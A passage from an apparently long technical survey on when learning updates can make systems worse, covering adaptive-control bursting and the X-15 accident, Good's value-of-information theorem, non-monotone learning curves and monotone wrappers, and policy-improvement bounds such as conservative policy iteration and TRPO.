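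*On the Regret of Recursive Methods for Discrete-Time Adaptive Control with Matched Uncertainty* (Karapetyan, Balta and colleagues, 2024) studies an estimator that uses all past data in every round and penalises large changes to its estimate. The parameter error never grows, and after one sufficiently informative period it shrinks by a fixed factor per round. The total regret is finite, but it is larger the longer that period takes to arrive. A common alternative that gradually forgets old data needs persistent excitation for a similar result.

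Calm periods do more damage when there are disturbances. Suppose the plant from the opening example also receives a constant push of 0.1, which the model leaves out, and the estimate starts out exactly right:

$$y_{t+1}=-\tilde a_t\,y_t+0.1.$$

The output settles near 0.1. The controller treats this as an error in its estimate of $a$ and raises the estimate a little each round. Each increase brings the next output closer to the target, so every update is an improvement by that measure. After about 235 rounds, the output has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 and $\tilde a_t$ has reached 1. Beyond that point the loop is unstable, and any small deviation changes sign and grows each round. With $\tilde a_t$ at 1.2, for example, a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 0.1 within 26 rounds.

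The oscillation then corrects the estimate, because the update lowers $\hat a_t$ when consecutive outputs have opposite signs. The loop becomes stable again, and the drift starts over. Control engineers call these outbreaks of oscillation after long calm periods "bursting". This example is the reverse of the table, because each update during the drift helps in the next round, but together the updates destabilise the system.

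One remedy is to add excitation. Gibson and Acharya describe controllers that add random noise to their inputs. The variance of the noise shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, because constant noise would make regret grow linearly. Over 10,000 rounds the variances sum to about 200. Another remedy is a leak, which pulls the estimate back towards zero whenever it leaves a set known to contain the true value. If $a$ is 0.5 and the engineer knows that it lies between 0 and 1, a strong enough leak stops the drift at an estimation error of about 0.5, and the loop stays stable. The proof is weaker, though, because with a bounded disturbance the Lyapunov function is guaranteed to fall only when it is already large. The signals therefore stay bounded, but the error need not go to zero.

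### Dynamics that the model leaves out

A constant disturbance is a mild departure from the model. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examines what happens to existing algorithms when the plant also has fast dynamics that the model ignores.

In their best-known example, the controller treats the plant as a first-order system with transfer function $2/(s+1)$, and the reference model is $3/(s+3)$. A transfer function describes how a system responds to inputs of different frequencies. The feedback gain sets how strongly the controller reacts to the output, and a gain of 1 matches the reference model exactly. If the plant really were first-order, every higher gain would be stable too, so the proof places no upper limit on the gain.

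The actual plant has an extra factor, $229/(s^2+30s+229)$, which hardly affects slow signals. With a feedback gain $k$, stability now depends on the polynomial

$$s^3+31s^2+259s+229+458k,$$

and the loop is stable only if $31\times259>229+458k$, or $k<17.03$. At about 2.6 cycles per second the plant responds half a cycle late, so a correction at that frequency pushes in the wrong direction.

The adaptation can drive the gain past this limit. The gain changes in proportion to the tracking error times the output. If a disturbance makes the output oscillate around a constant target, this product is positive on average, so the gain keeps rising. Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to two operators with infinite gain in the error equations, so bounded signals can have unbounded effects. Sinusoidal targets at particular frequencies can also cause the instability.

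The Lyapunov proofs remain correct, but they don't apply to such a plant. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists modifications that engineers developed to counter these instabilities, and later work on guaranteed robustness margins. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, give a solution for linear plants whose full state the controller can measure. It confines the parameters to a fixed set and uses the fact that the system behaves linearly when the parameters are on the boundary of that set.

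### The X-15 crash of 1967

Histories of adaptive control often cite the loss of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, on 15 November 1967. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace flight accident up to then to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

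The controller, the MH-96, had no Lyapunov stability proof. Its designers wanted the highest gain the aircraft could tolerate, because a high gain makes the response nearly the same at every speed and altitude. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), a gain changer raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate at the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

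This failed when the gain changer couldn't detect the oscillation. The mechanical linkages had some slack, so in quiet periods small movements never reached the control surfaces. The gains drifted above the critical value, and the controls shook briefly once a movement was large enough to take up the slack, a pattern that resembles bursting. The engineers largely fixed this problem before the first flight. On two later flights, large commands saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation. The gain rose past its critical value, and the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll.

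Still, most of the system's 65 flights went well, and pilots generally rated it at least as highly as the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s, especially on re-entry.

On the last flight, electrical trouble began a minute after launch, and the aircraft gradually turned away from its flight path. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this timeline for the end:

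| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to oscillate, moving the control surfaces at their maximum rate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The official accounts differ on how the aircraft got into the spin. NASA's *Michael J. Adams* reports that the accident board blamed the change of heading on a combination of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to arcing in experimental equipment that nobody had tested for flight conditions, and to the failure of the aircraft's systems and ground control to warn the pilot. They found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments.

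The two accounts agree that the controller did not start the spin, but that its oscillation broke up the aircraft. According to NASA's history, Adams had a good chance of recovering at that point. Barshi and colleagues add that the MH-96 was known to oscillate near maximum gain, and that switching it off, as the procedure required, would probably have prevented the oscillation.

According to a NASA report quoted in a caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight*, the aircraft crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". This explanation leaves out the spin and the electrical failure. "Stable" is also a strange word for a controller designed to work at the edge of instability.

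In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the dive and the oscillating gains, but not the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin. A modern controller with a stability proof handled the same fault. Dydek and colleagues conclude that such a controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 missions safely. One simulated fault is weak evidence for that, particularly since the controller's proof covers exactly this kind of fault.

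### When regret implies stability

Regret bounds and stability proofs come from separate research communities, but under some conditions a regret bound implies stability. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) shows this for linear systems with bounded disturbances and linear feedback, $u_t=-K_tx_t$. In this setting, even linear regret, which would be a failure in online learning, implies asymptotic stability. That is, without disturbances the state stays bounded and returns to zero.

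For systems and feedback that don't change over time, linear regret and asymptotic stability are equivalent, because total cost grows linearly in a stable system and can grow faster in an unstable one. Suppose the state follows $x_{t+1}=Fx_t+w_t$ from a start at zero, with disturbances of at most 1, and each round costs $x_t^2$. With $F=0.9$, the state never exceeds 10, so 10,000 rounds cost at most a million. With $F=1$, a disturbance that always pushes the same way makes the state grow like $t$, so the total cost over $T$ rounds is about $T^3/3$, or over 300 billion for 10,000 rounds. Since a stabilising controller exists and has linear cost, the second system's regret cannot be linear.

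This inference requires that a large state produce a large cost. Karapetyan and colleagues assume that every round costs at least a fixed multiple of $\|x_t\|^2$, and they show that the result can fail with discounting. For example, consider a plant $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ with the cost $0.5^t(x_t^2+10u_t^2)$ in round $t$. This cost gives control a large weight and later rounds little weight, so the best controller only slows the growth of the state from 20% to about 5.6% per round. If the state starts at 1 and there are no disturbances, the total cost is 2.73. The regret is zero because no controller does better, but after 100 rounds the state is about 230 and still growing.

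The theorem also lets the feedback $K_t$ change over time only if the changes don't depend on the states and inputs that the controller observes. This restriction matters more for learning systems because it excludes controllers that learn from their own trajectories. Karapetyan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Marko Nonhoff and Matthias Müller obtained a related result in 2022 for nonlinear systems without noise. If the cost function is constant over time, bounded dynamic regret implies that the best steady state is asymptotically stable. The converse fails because a stable system may approach that state too slowly to keep regret bounded. For example, if the state is $1/\sqrt t$ and the cost is its square, the state goes to zero but the total cost over $T$ steps grows like $\ln T$. *Data-driven online convex optimization for control of dynamical systems* (2021) gives an algorithm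 whose dynamic regret bound grows in proportion to the total movement of the best inputs and outputs, so the bound stops growing once the cost functions stop changing.

For controllers that do learn, the argument often runs the other way, with stability as an assumption. Boffi, Tu and Slotine (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, assume that the plant would be incrementally stable if the controller cancelled the unknown part perfectly. Roughly, two runs with the same noise then approach each other, and small differences in input cause only small differences in state. This turns accurate prediction into good control:

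$$\text{control regret}\;\le\;C\sqrt T\,\sqrt{\text{total expected squared prediction error}}.$$

With gradient descent, the total prediction error over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$, so control regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, or 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. A method that also uses curvature reduces the regret to order $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. Without noise, another algorithm has constant regret if the designer knows a suitable Lyapunov function for the plant.

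### Bounded on average

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) proves stability for a learning controller without assuming incremental stability. The result covers a broad class of nonlinear models, including common neural networks. In each round, the controller fits the model to all past data by least squares, then chooses the input that would be right if the fitted model were true.

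A good fit to past data does not guarantee stability, as one of Li's examples shows. Each candidate model agrees with the plant except when the output is near one particular value, which differs from model to model. In each round, the controller picks the model that is wrong near the current output. That model fits all past data perfectly, because the output has never been near this value before. It wrongly predicts a large fall, the controller compensates, and the output doubles. Starting from 1, the output passes a million after 20 rounds. An acceptance rule based on past data would have approved every update, since no model fits better.

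Li rules this out by requiring the estimates to stay in a fixed bounded set that contains the true parameters. Li's other main assumptions are that differences between models grow at most linearly with the signals, that the controller can always find an input that its model predicts will hit the target, and that large inputs eventually show up in the outputs. The last assumption plays much the same role as a cost that reveals the state. Neither persistent excitation nor parameter convergence is required.

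Regret here is the total squared difference between the predictions of the fitted model and those of the true one. Li proves that it is sublinear with probability one, and three results follow:

- The average of $y_t^2+u_t^2$ stays bounded.
- The largest squared signal up to round $T$ grows more slowly than $T$.
- The average squared tracking error converges to the variance of the noise, which no controller can beat.

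None of these three results guarantees that the signals stay bounded. Suppose the controller tracks perfectly apart from noise, except that the squared output jumps to $2^{0.9k}$ in round $2^k$ for every $k$. The output is then 512 in round $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) and about 11,600 in round $2^{30}$. The jumps up to those rounds add about 0.54 and 0.27 to the average squared output, and their share goes to zero over time. All three results hold, but a machine with a fixed load limit would break at one of the peaks.

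Some growth is unavoidable if the noise has no upper limit, because the largest of a million Gaussian disturbances is about five standard deviations. Two steps in Li's proof combine to give a tighter limit on the peaks for models whose predictions change at most in proportion to their parameters. With Gaussian noise, the largest squared signal in these models grows more slowly than any power of $T$. This rules out the jumps above but is not a fixed bound.

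Under the same condition, and with well-behaved noise, Li shows that average regret shrinks at least as fast as $(\ln T/T)^{2/(d+2)}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. Ignoring constants, this bound after a million rounds is 0.004 for two parameters and 0.98 for a thousand. Li also proves that the rate is the best possible in general for this controller, so for neural networks of realistic size the theorem guarantees that tracking eventually becomes good but gives no useful time scale.

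The controller also tolerates unmodelled dynamics whose effect is at most a small fraction $\delta$ of the signals. Average signals stay bounded, and the tracking error gains a term of order $\delta^{4/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.001$, this term is 0.1 times a constant. The theorem guarantees that some positive $\delta$ is small enough for these bounds to hold. Li warns that a larger network may fit the plant better and so reduce $\delta$, but may also reduce how much error the controller can tolerate.

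## Whether more data improves a learner every time

In most of the examples so far, updates did harm because the losses changed, an opponent reacted or the model left something out. This section covers the case where the world stays the same and the learner only gets more evidence about it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility, as calculated from the agent's own beliefs. Janina Hosiasson had already published a proof in 1931, and Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, proves it in a note published sixty years after his death.

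Let $U(a,s)$ be the utility of act $a$ in state $s$, let $P$ be the agent's probabilities, and let $e$ range over the possible results of an observation. Then

$$\max_a\sum_sP(s)U(a,s)=\max_a\sum_eP(e)\sum_sP(s|e)U(a,s)\le\sum_eP(e)\max_a\sum_sP(s|e)U(a,s).$$

The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each result. An agent that looks first can still choose the act it would have chosen now, whatever the result, so it expects to lose nothing by looking. It expects to gain if some possible result would make another act better.

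Suppose an engineer thinks a part has a 60% chance of being faulty, and a free test is right 80% of the time whether or not the part is faulty. Without the test, the engineer's best guess is "faulty". After a negative result, the probability of a fault is 27%, so the best guess changes to "sound".

| Case | Probability | Guess without the test | Guess with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, positive result | 0.48 | Right | Right |
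| Faulty, negative result | 0.12 | Right | Wrong |
| Sound, positive result | 0.08 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sound, negative result | 0.32 | Wrong | Right |

The expected success rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but with probability 0.12 the test turns a right guess into a wrong one. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only in expectation, not in every case.

The expectation also depends on the engineer's beliefs. If 90% of such parts are in fact faulty, always guessing "faulty" is right 90% of the time, while following the test is right only 80% of the time.

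The theorem assumes that the observation has no cost and doesn't affect the conditions that determine whether the acts succeed. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning, replacing $P(s)$ with $P(s|e)$. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" without such restrictions. For example, a card player who peeks at an opponent's hand may do worse if the opponent notices and plays differently. According to Wheeler, Bayesian lore holds that such cases are not real exceptions because they involve a hidden cost of learning.

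That reply is less convincing for agents with imprecise beliefs. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to them under the plausible existing decision theories. Suppose a bet pays 3 if a fair coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails, so its expected value is 1. An agent has no idea how likely some unrelated claim is, so it allows any probability from 0 to 1. It can find out for free whether "heads" and the claim have the same truth value. After either answer, its probability for heads also ranges from 0 to 1. If it judges bets by their worst expected value, it now refuses a bet it would otherwise have accepted, so it would have done better not to ask.

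### Consistent but not monotone

Good's theorem averages over the worlds that the agent thinks possible. A learning curve holds the world fixed and averages over the training examples the learner might get. If $R(h)$ is the expected error of a classifier $h$ on fresh data, and $A(S_n)$ is the classifier that a learner $A$ produces from $n$ independent examples, the learning curve is

$$C(n)=\mathbb E_{S_n}\big[R(A(S_n))\big].$$

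A learner is consistent if $C(n)$ approaches the best possible error as $n$ grows, and universally consistent if it does so for every data distribution. It is monotone if $C(n+1)\le C(n)$ for every $n$ and every distribution. Sellke and Yin (2025) note in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that a Bayes-optimal learner with the right prior has a monotone curve after averaging over that prior. This is the counterpart of Good's theorem, and it doesn't guarantee a monotone curve for each individual distribution.

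Consistency doesn't imply monotonicity, just as a system that converges can still have bad rounds along the way. Even ordinary learners can get worse with more data. *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (Pestov, 2021) cites a textbook case in which nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, does better with one example than with two.

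In one such case, 10% of the data lie exactly at 0 and have label 1, while the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and have label 0. With one training example, the learner gives everything the same label. Its error is 10% if the example has label 0 and 90% if it has label 1, which averages to 18%. With two examples, there is an 18% chance of getting one of each label. The point at 0 is then the nearest neighbour for five eighths of the interval on average, and the error is about 56%. This raises the expected error across all cases to 19.1%. The expected error still goes to zero as the number of examples grows, because the nearest examples with label 0 get closer to the point at 0.

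### A rare example that ruins the fit

*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* proves that several standard methods have no sample size beyond which more data never makes the learner worse. In one of its examples, a learner fits a line through the origin, $y=hx$, by least squares. Each data point is either $a$, with input 1 and output 1, or $b$, with input 0.1 and output 1. Point $a$ occurs with probability $q=0.00001$.

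A sample that contains only $b$ gives a slope of 10. This fits $b$ exactly and has a squared error of 81 on $a$, which almost never matters. But if $a$ turns up once among $n$ examples, its larger input pulls the slope towards 1, and the squared error on $b$ becomes $0.81/(1+0.01(n-1))^2$. As long as $nq$ is small, the average loss is therefore about

$$q\left(81+\frac{0.81\,n}{(1+0.01(n-1))^2}\right).$$

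More data make the sample more likely to include $a$, but they also dilute the influence of $a$. The first effect is stronger up to 99 examples.

| Training examples | Average loss, in units of 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 87.8 |
| 50 | 99.2 |
| 99 | 101.4 |
| 1,000 | 87.6 |
| 10,000 | 81.7 |
| Unlimited | 80.9 |

The loss increases by 24% and takes about 9,000 examples to return to its value after one example. If $b$ has input 0.01 instead, and $a$ is rare enough, the loss peaks at about 10,000 examples. So for any sample size, there is some distribution for which the next example increases the loss on average.

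The same paper proves this for the absolute loss, for the hinge loss that support vector machines use, and for estimating the variance of a normal distribution. Numerical examples also show that the usual remedies can fail. Adding an intercept to the line doesn't always help, and in one case a small penalty on large slopes made a monotone curve non-monotone.

None of this contradicts learning theory's bounds on excess error, which shrink as the sample grows. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) points out that the error doesn't have to fall each time its bound does, and that some learning curves oscillate forever.

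In the least-squares example, no line through the origin fits both points. The 2019 paper left open whether maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, is monotone when the model is correct. Sellke and Yin prove that it is for normal distributions with unknown covariance in any dimension, with known or unknown mean, and for gamma distributions with unknown scale. Variants of the language model GPT-5.2 Pro found all the proofs. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with known mean, the expected excess log loss is

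$$\frac12\Big(\psi(n/2)-\ln(n/2)+\frac{n}{n-2}-1\Big)\qquad\text{for }n>2,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. This is 0.82 for three examples, 0.36 for four and 0.07 for ten. Each further example helps, but by less than the one before.

### More data near the number of parameters

Even a correct model doesn't guarantee that more data will improve a learner every time. In the 1990s Robert Duin observed that the error of a linear classifier can rise as the number of examples approaches the number of input dimensions. Researchers called this "peaking", and it attracted new attention around 2018 as part of "double descent", in which the error falls, rises and falls again, usually as the model gets larger.

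Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied the version in which the model stays the same and the data set grows. The true relation is linear with $d=1{,}000$ parameters, whose squares add up to 1, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2=0.01$. Gradient descent starts from zero, so when several parameter settings fit the data perfectly, it finds the smallest. The expected excess error is approximately

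$$1-\frac nd+\sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n}\quad(n<d),\qquad \sigma^2\frac{d}{n-d}\quad(n>d).$$

| Examples | 500 | 900 | 950 | 990 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Nakkiran's measurements, averaged over 50 trials, closely match the formula. A developer with 990 examples would get much better results by discarding 90 of them. When there are far fewer than 1,000 examples, many parameter settings fit the data, including some with small values, but at exactly 1,000 only one setting fits, and it needs very large values to reproduce the noise. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) later worked out how the error varies from sample to sample and used confidence intervals to confirm that more data can hurt.

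Neural networks can behave similarly. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) summarises experiments from 2019 in which medium-sized networks trained for a fixed, large number of passes did better with less data. The researchers could not reproduce this at any model size when they used early stopping, which ends training before the network overfits. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proposes another remedy, a well-chosen penalty on large parameters. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models. The peak in error therefore seems largely avoidable in practice. However, scaling studies measure only a few widely spaced sample sizes, so a smooth scaling curve is weak evidence about single updates.

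In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves on 72 smaller tabular classification data sets, with 25 repetitions for each curve. They counted a rise in error only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. By this test, 11.1% of the curves were non-monotone. In 7.1%, the error rose and had not recovered by the largest sample, a pattern called "dipping". Dipping can be permanent, in which case more data doesn't help, but some of these curves might have recovered with larger samples.

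Yan and colleagues call a learning curve ill-behaved if it rises, or if its improvements don't steadily diminish. The share of ill-behaved curves varied widely by learner, from 1.5% for decision trees and 3.0% for random forests to 27.9% for a simple neural network and 58.1% for one kind of support vector machine. Rescaling the inputs largely fixed the problem for the neural network, but for few of the other learners. All the learners used fixed settings, so tuning them might remove some of the problems.

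### The conjecture about smart rules

In 1996 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi called a learning rule "smart" if its expected error never rises with more data, whatever the distribution. They conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart. Pestov refuted the conjecture 25 years later for problems with two labels.

Pestov's rule divides the input space into cells and gives each cell the majority label of its examples. With fixed cells, more data never increases the expected error. But a universally consistent rule has to keep dividing its cells to capture finer detail, which can increase the error.

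For example, suppose 5% of the data in a cell have label 1 and three examples vote. The expected error is 5.65%. Now divide the cell into two equal halves, with all the label 1 data in one half, where they make up 10%. If three examples vote in each half, the expected error is 12.24% in that half and zero in the other, for an average of 6.12%. The best prediction is still 0 everywhere, but the learner makes more mistakes with twice as many examples because a majority for label 1 is now more likely in the half that contains it.

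The danger is greatest when nearly all the examples in a cell have the same label. Pestov's rule therefore sets some examples aside to estimate the share of each label, and divides a cell only if neither share is too close to zero. Since this check can be wrong, the rule keeps its old classifier until it has many more examples, and only then starts a new round of divisions. Pestov proves that, for every distribution, the expected error never rises and approaches the best possible error.

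### Making any learner monotone

The obvious way to make a learner monotone is to keep the old classifier unless a new one does better on validation data. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) requires the new classifier to pass a hypothesis test, which makes the learning curve monotone with high probability. In experiments, the monotone version sometimes learned more slowly. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) asks whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

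Validation alone can't guarantee that a learner's expected error never rises with more data. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, any chance of accepting it raises the expected error above the incumbent's. Rejecting every candidate avoids this, but then the learner never improves. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues solve this problem in *Monotone Learning* (2022) by adding random errors to the learner's output and reducing them as the data grow.

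1. Split the data into blocks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, with a final block as large as the one before it.
2. Train the original learner on the blocks so far, and compare this candidate with the incumbent on the next block. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it wins by a set margin.
3. After the last comparison, use the final block to choose between the incumbent and its exact opposite, which swaps the two labels.
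4. If the final block has $n$ examples, replace this choice with a random one between the two with probability $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

Step 3 keeps the expected error at or below one half, so the random choice in step 4 can only increase it. When the final block grows from $n$ to $4n$, the probability of a random choice falls by $1/(4\sqrt n)$. The margin in step 2 keeps the probability of accepting a worse candidate at or below this same amount. If the incumbent's expected error after step 3 is $G$, making the random choice less often lowers the expected error by at least $\tfrac{1}{4\sqrt n}(\tfrac12-G)$. A mistaken switch raises the expected error by at most $\tfrac12-G$, so on average the decrease from fewer random choices is at least as large as the increase from mistaken switches.

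For example, suppose the incumbent's error after step 3 is 10% and the final block grows from 64 to 256 examples. The noise raises the error to 12.5% with 64 examples, but only to 11.25% with 256. Mistaken switches add at most 1.25 percentage points on average, so the expected error with the larger block is still at most 12.5%. A single run can still switch to a worse classifier.

The method works with any learner and any finite number of labels. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the new learner's expected error with $m$ examples is at most the original learner's expected error with some number of examples between about $m/30$ and $m$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\log m/m}$. They leave open whether a monotone learner can match the best known rates without the extra logarithm, and whether the result extends to other losses.

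The method needs a lot of data in practice. Kam (2023) calculates in *Towards a Linear-Data Monotone Wrapper Algorithm for Machine Learning Algorithms* that about 85.7% of the data go into the last comparison and the final block, which leaves about a seventh for training. The margin is also very conservative. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and the first classifier gives everything the same label, so it is wrong two thirds of the time. Even a perfect candidate then needs a validation block of at least 12,891 examples to replace it. The first block that large has 16,384 examples, so the first switch requires 38,229 examples in total. The method then ignores any further examples until it has 152,917.

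Kam tried adding a constant amount of validation data at each step instead of quadrupling it. If the classifiers' errors are independent, choosing the best performer from a fixed set is then monotone, meaning that the expected error never rises as data are added. But the expected error could still rise when a new classifier joined the set at each step, as happens in a system that keeps proposing candidates.

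## Bounds that certify a single policy update

Several bounds use data from the current policy to guarantee that a candidate policy is no worse. This is harder than comparing two classifiers, which can label the same validation examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent's choices determine which situations it meets, so the current policy's data may not cover the situations that matter for the candidate.

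A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead weighted by $\gamma^t$. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, instead of following $\pi$ straight away. $J(\pi)$ is $V_\pi$ averaged over the starting states.

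### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference between any two policies as a sum of advantages:

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tA_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The advantages are those of the old policy $\pi$, but the states and actions come from running the new policy $\pi'$. The proof is another telescoping sum.

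1. By definition, $A_\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)$.
2. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up all steps. The later values cancel, which leaves $\sum_t\gamma^tr_t-V_\pi(s_0)$.
3. Under the new policy, the expectation of the first term is $J(\pi')$. The expectation of the second is $J(\pi)$, because both policies start from the same distribution of states.

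If the new policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state, the update cannot make the policy worse. Policy iteration relies on this when it switches to the best action in every state at once. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the method improves monotonically up to the optimal policy if the agent stores a separate value for every state, but errors in approximate values often lead it to choose the wrong actions. Kakade and Langford cite a bound showing that if the values are off by at most $e$, the new policy's value can fall by up to $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is 198 times the error.

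Suppose a courier's old policy always takes a slow road worth 0.5. A fast road leads to a junction where the correct turn is worth 1 and the wrong turn is worth 0. The old policy would make the correct turn there, so taking the fast road has an advantage of 0.5. The new policy takes the fast road but makes the wrong turn, because there are no data from the junction. Its advantage averaged over the states that the old policy visits is 0.5, but it earns 0.5 less than the old policy.

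Now let the courier follow the new policy with probability $\alpha$ at each choice and the old one otherwise. The actual gain is $0.5\alpha-\alpha^2$.

| Share of the new policy, $\alpha$ | Gain predicted from the old policy's states | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

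Conservative policy iteration, Kakade and Langford's algorithm, makes this kind of mixture at every update. Let $\mathbb A$ be the new policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any state. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\Big).$$

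Until the agent first takes an action from the new policy, it visits states as often as it would under the old one. The prediction can be wrong only if the agent takes a second action from the new policy, in a state that the first one led to. For small $\alpha$, the possible harm therefore grows like $\alpha^2$, while the predicted gain grows like $\alpha$.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=1$ and an average advantage of 0.1, the bound guarantees improvement only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0005. The guaranteed gain is largest when $\alpha$ is about half that, and is then 0.0013.

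The full algorithm uses a procedure that returns candidate policies whose average advantage is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best possible. It estimates each candidate's advantage from samples and stops when the estimate is too small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $J$ is rescaled to the same range, then with high probability every update improves performance by at least $\tau^2/72$, and the algorithm stops after at most $72/\tau^2$ updates. For $\tau=0.1$, the limit is 7,200 updates.

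This guarantee applies to performance from starting states the designer chooses, which may differ from those the agent will face in use. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update cannot in general improve performance from both sets of states.

### A penalty of nearly 40,000

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since the agent would have to keep all its old policies. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to arbitrary changes of policy:

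$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The surrogate $L$ estimates the new policy's performance using the states the old policy visits. The total variation distance $\alpha$ is the largest share of probability that the update moves between actions in any state, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. At the old policy, the penalty is zero and the bound equals the true performance. The maximum of the right-hand side is therefore at least the old policy's true performance, so an algorithm that maximises it never reduces performance.

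With $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages up to 1, the coefficient of $\alpha^2$ is 39,600. In the best case, the update moves probability from actions with an advantage of −1 to actions with an advantage of 1 in every state. This adds $2\alpha$ per step and, after discounting, $200\alpha$ in total. The certified gain is $200\alpha-39{,}600\alpha^2$, which is positive only if $\alpha$ is below 0.005. So no certified update can change the probability of any action by more than about half a percentage point.

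Schulman and colleagues accept that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. TRPO limits the average divergence over states rather than the divergence in each state, and it estimates advantages from samples. With a KL limit of 0.01 in every state, the penalty could reach 396, while the surrogate gain could not exceed 20.

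*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a weaker guarantee for steps of this size by bounding how much performance can fall. With a KL limit of 0.01 and the same discount and advantages, the bound allows a drop of about 1,400. The performance difference lemma already implies that no update can lose more than 100, so this bound is vacuous.

The 2015 bound still motivates methods for training language models, as in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). But a language model usually gets a single reward at the end of its answer, without discounting ($\gamma=1$). This makes the bound's penalty infinite, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so newer bounds use the length of the answer instead of $\gamma$.

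Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate these bounds in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* for an answer of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677, although the reward lies between 0 and 1. Their tightest bound is 4.1. For that bound, they assume that the two policies' distributions over whole answers are at most 0.05 apart, so no real gain could exceed 0.05. The bound could therefore certify an update only if the surrogate gain exceeded 4.1, about 80 times the largest possible real gain. They call their guarantee non-vacuous, which is hard to defend for this example.

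### What the larger steps do

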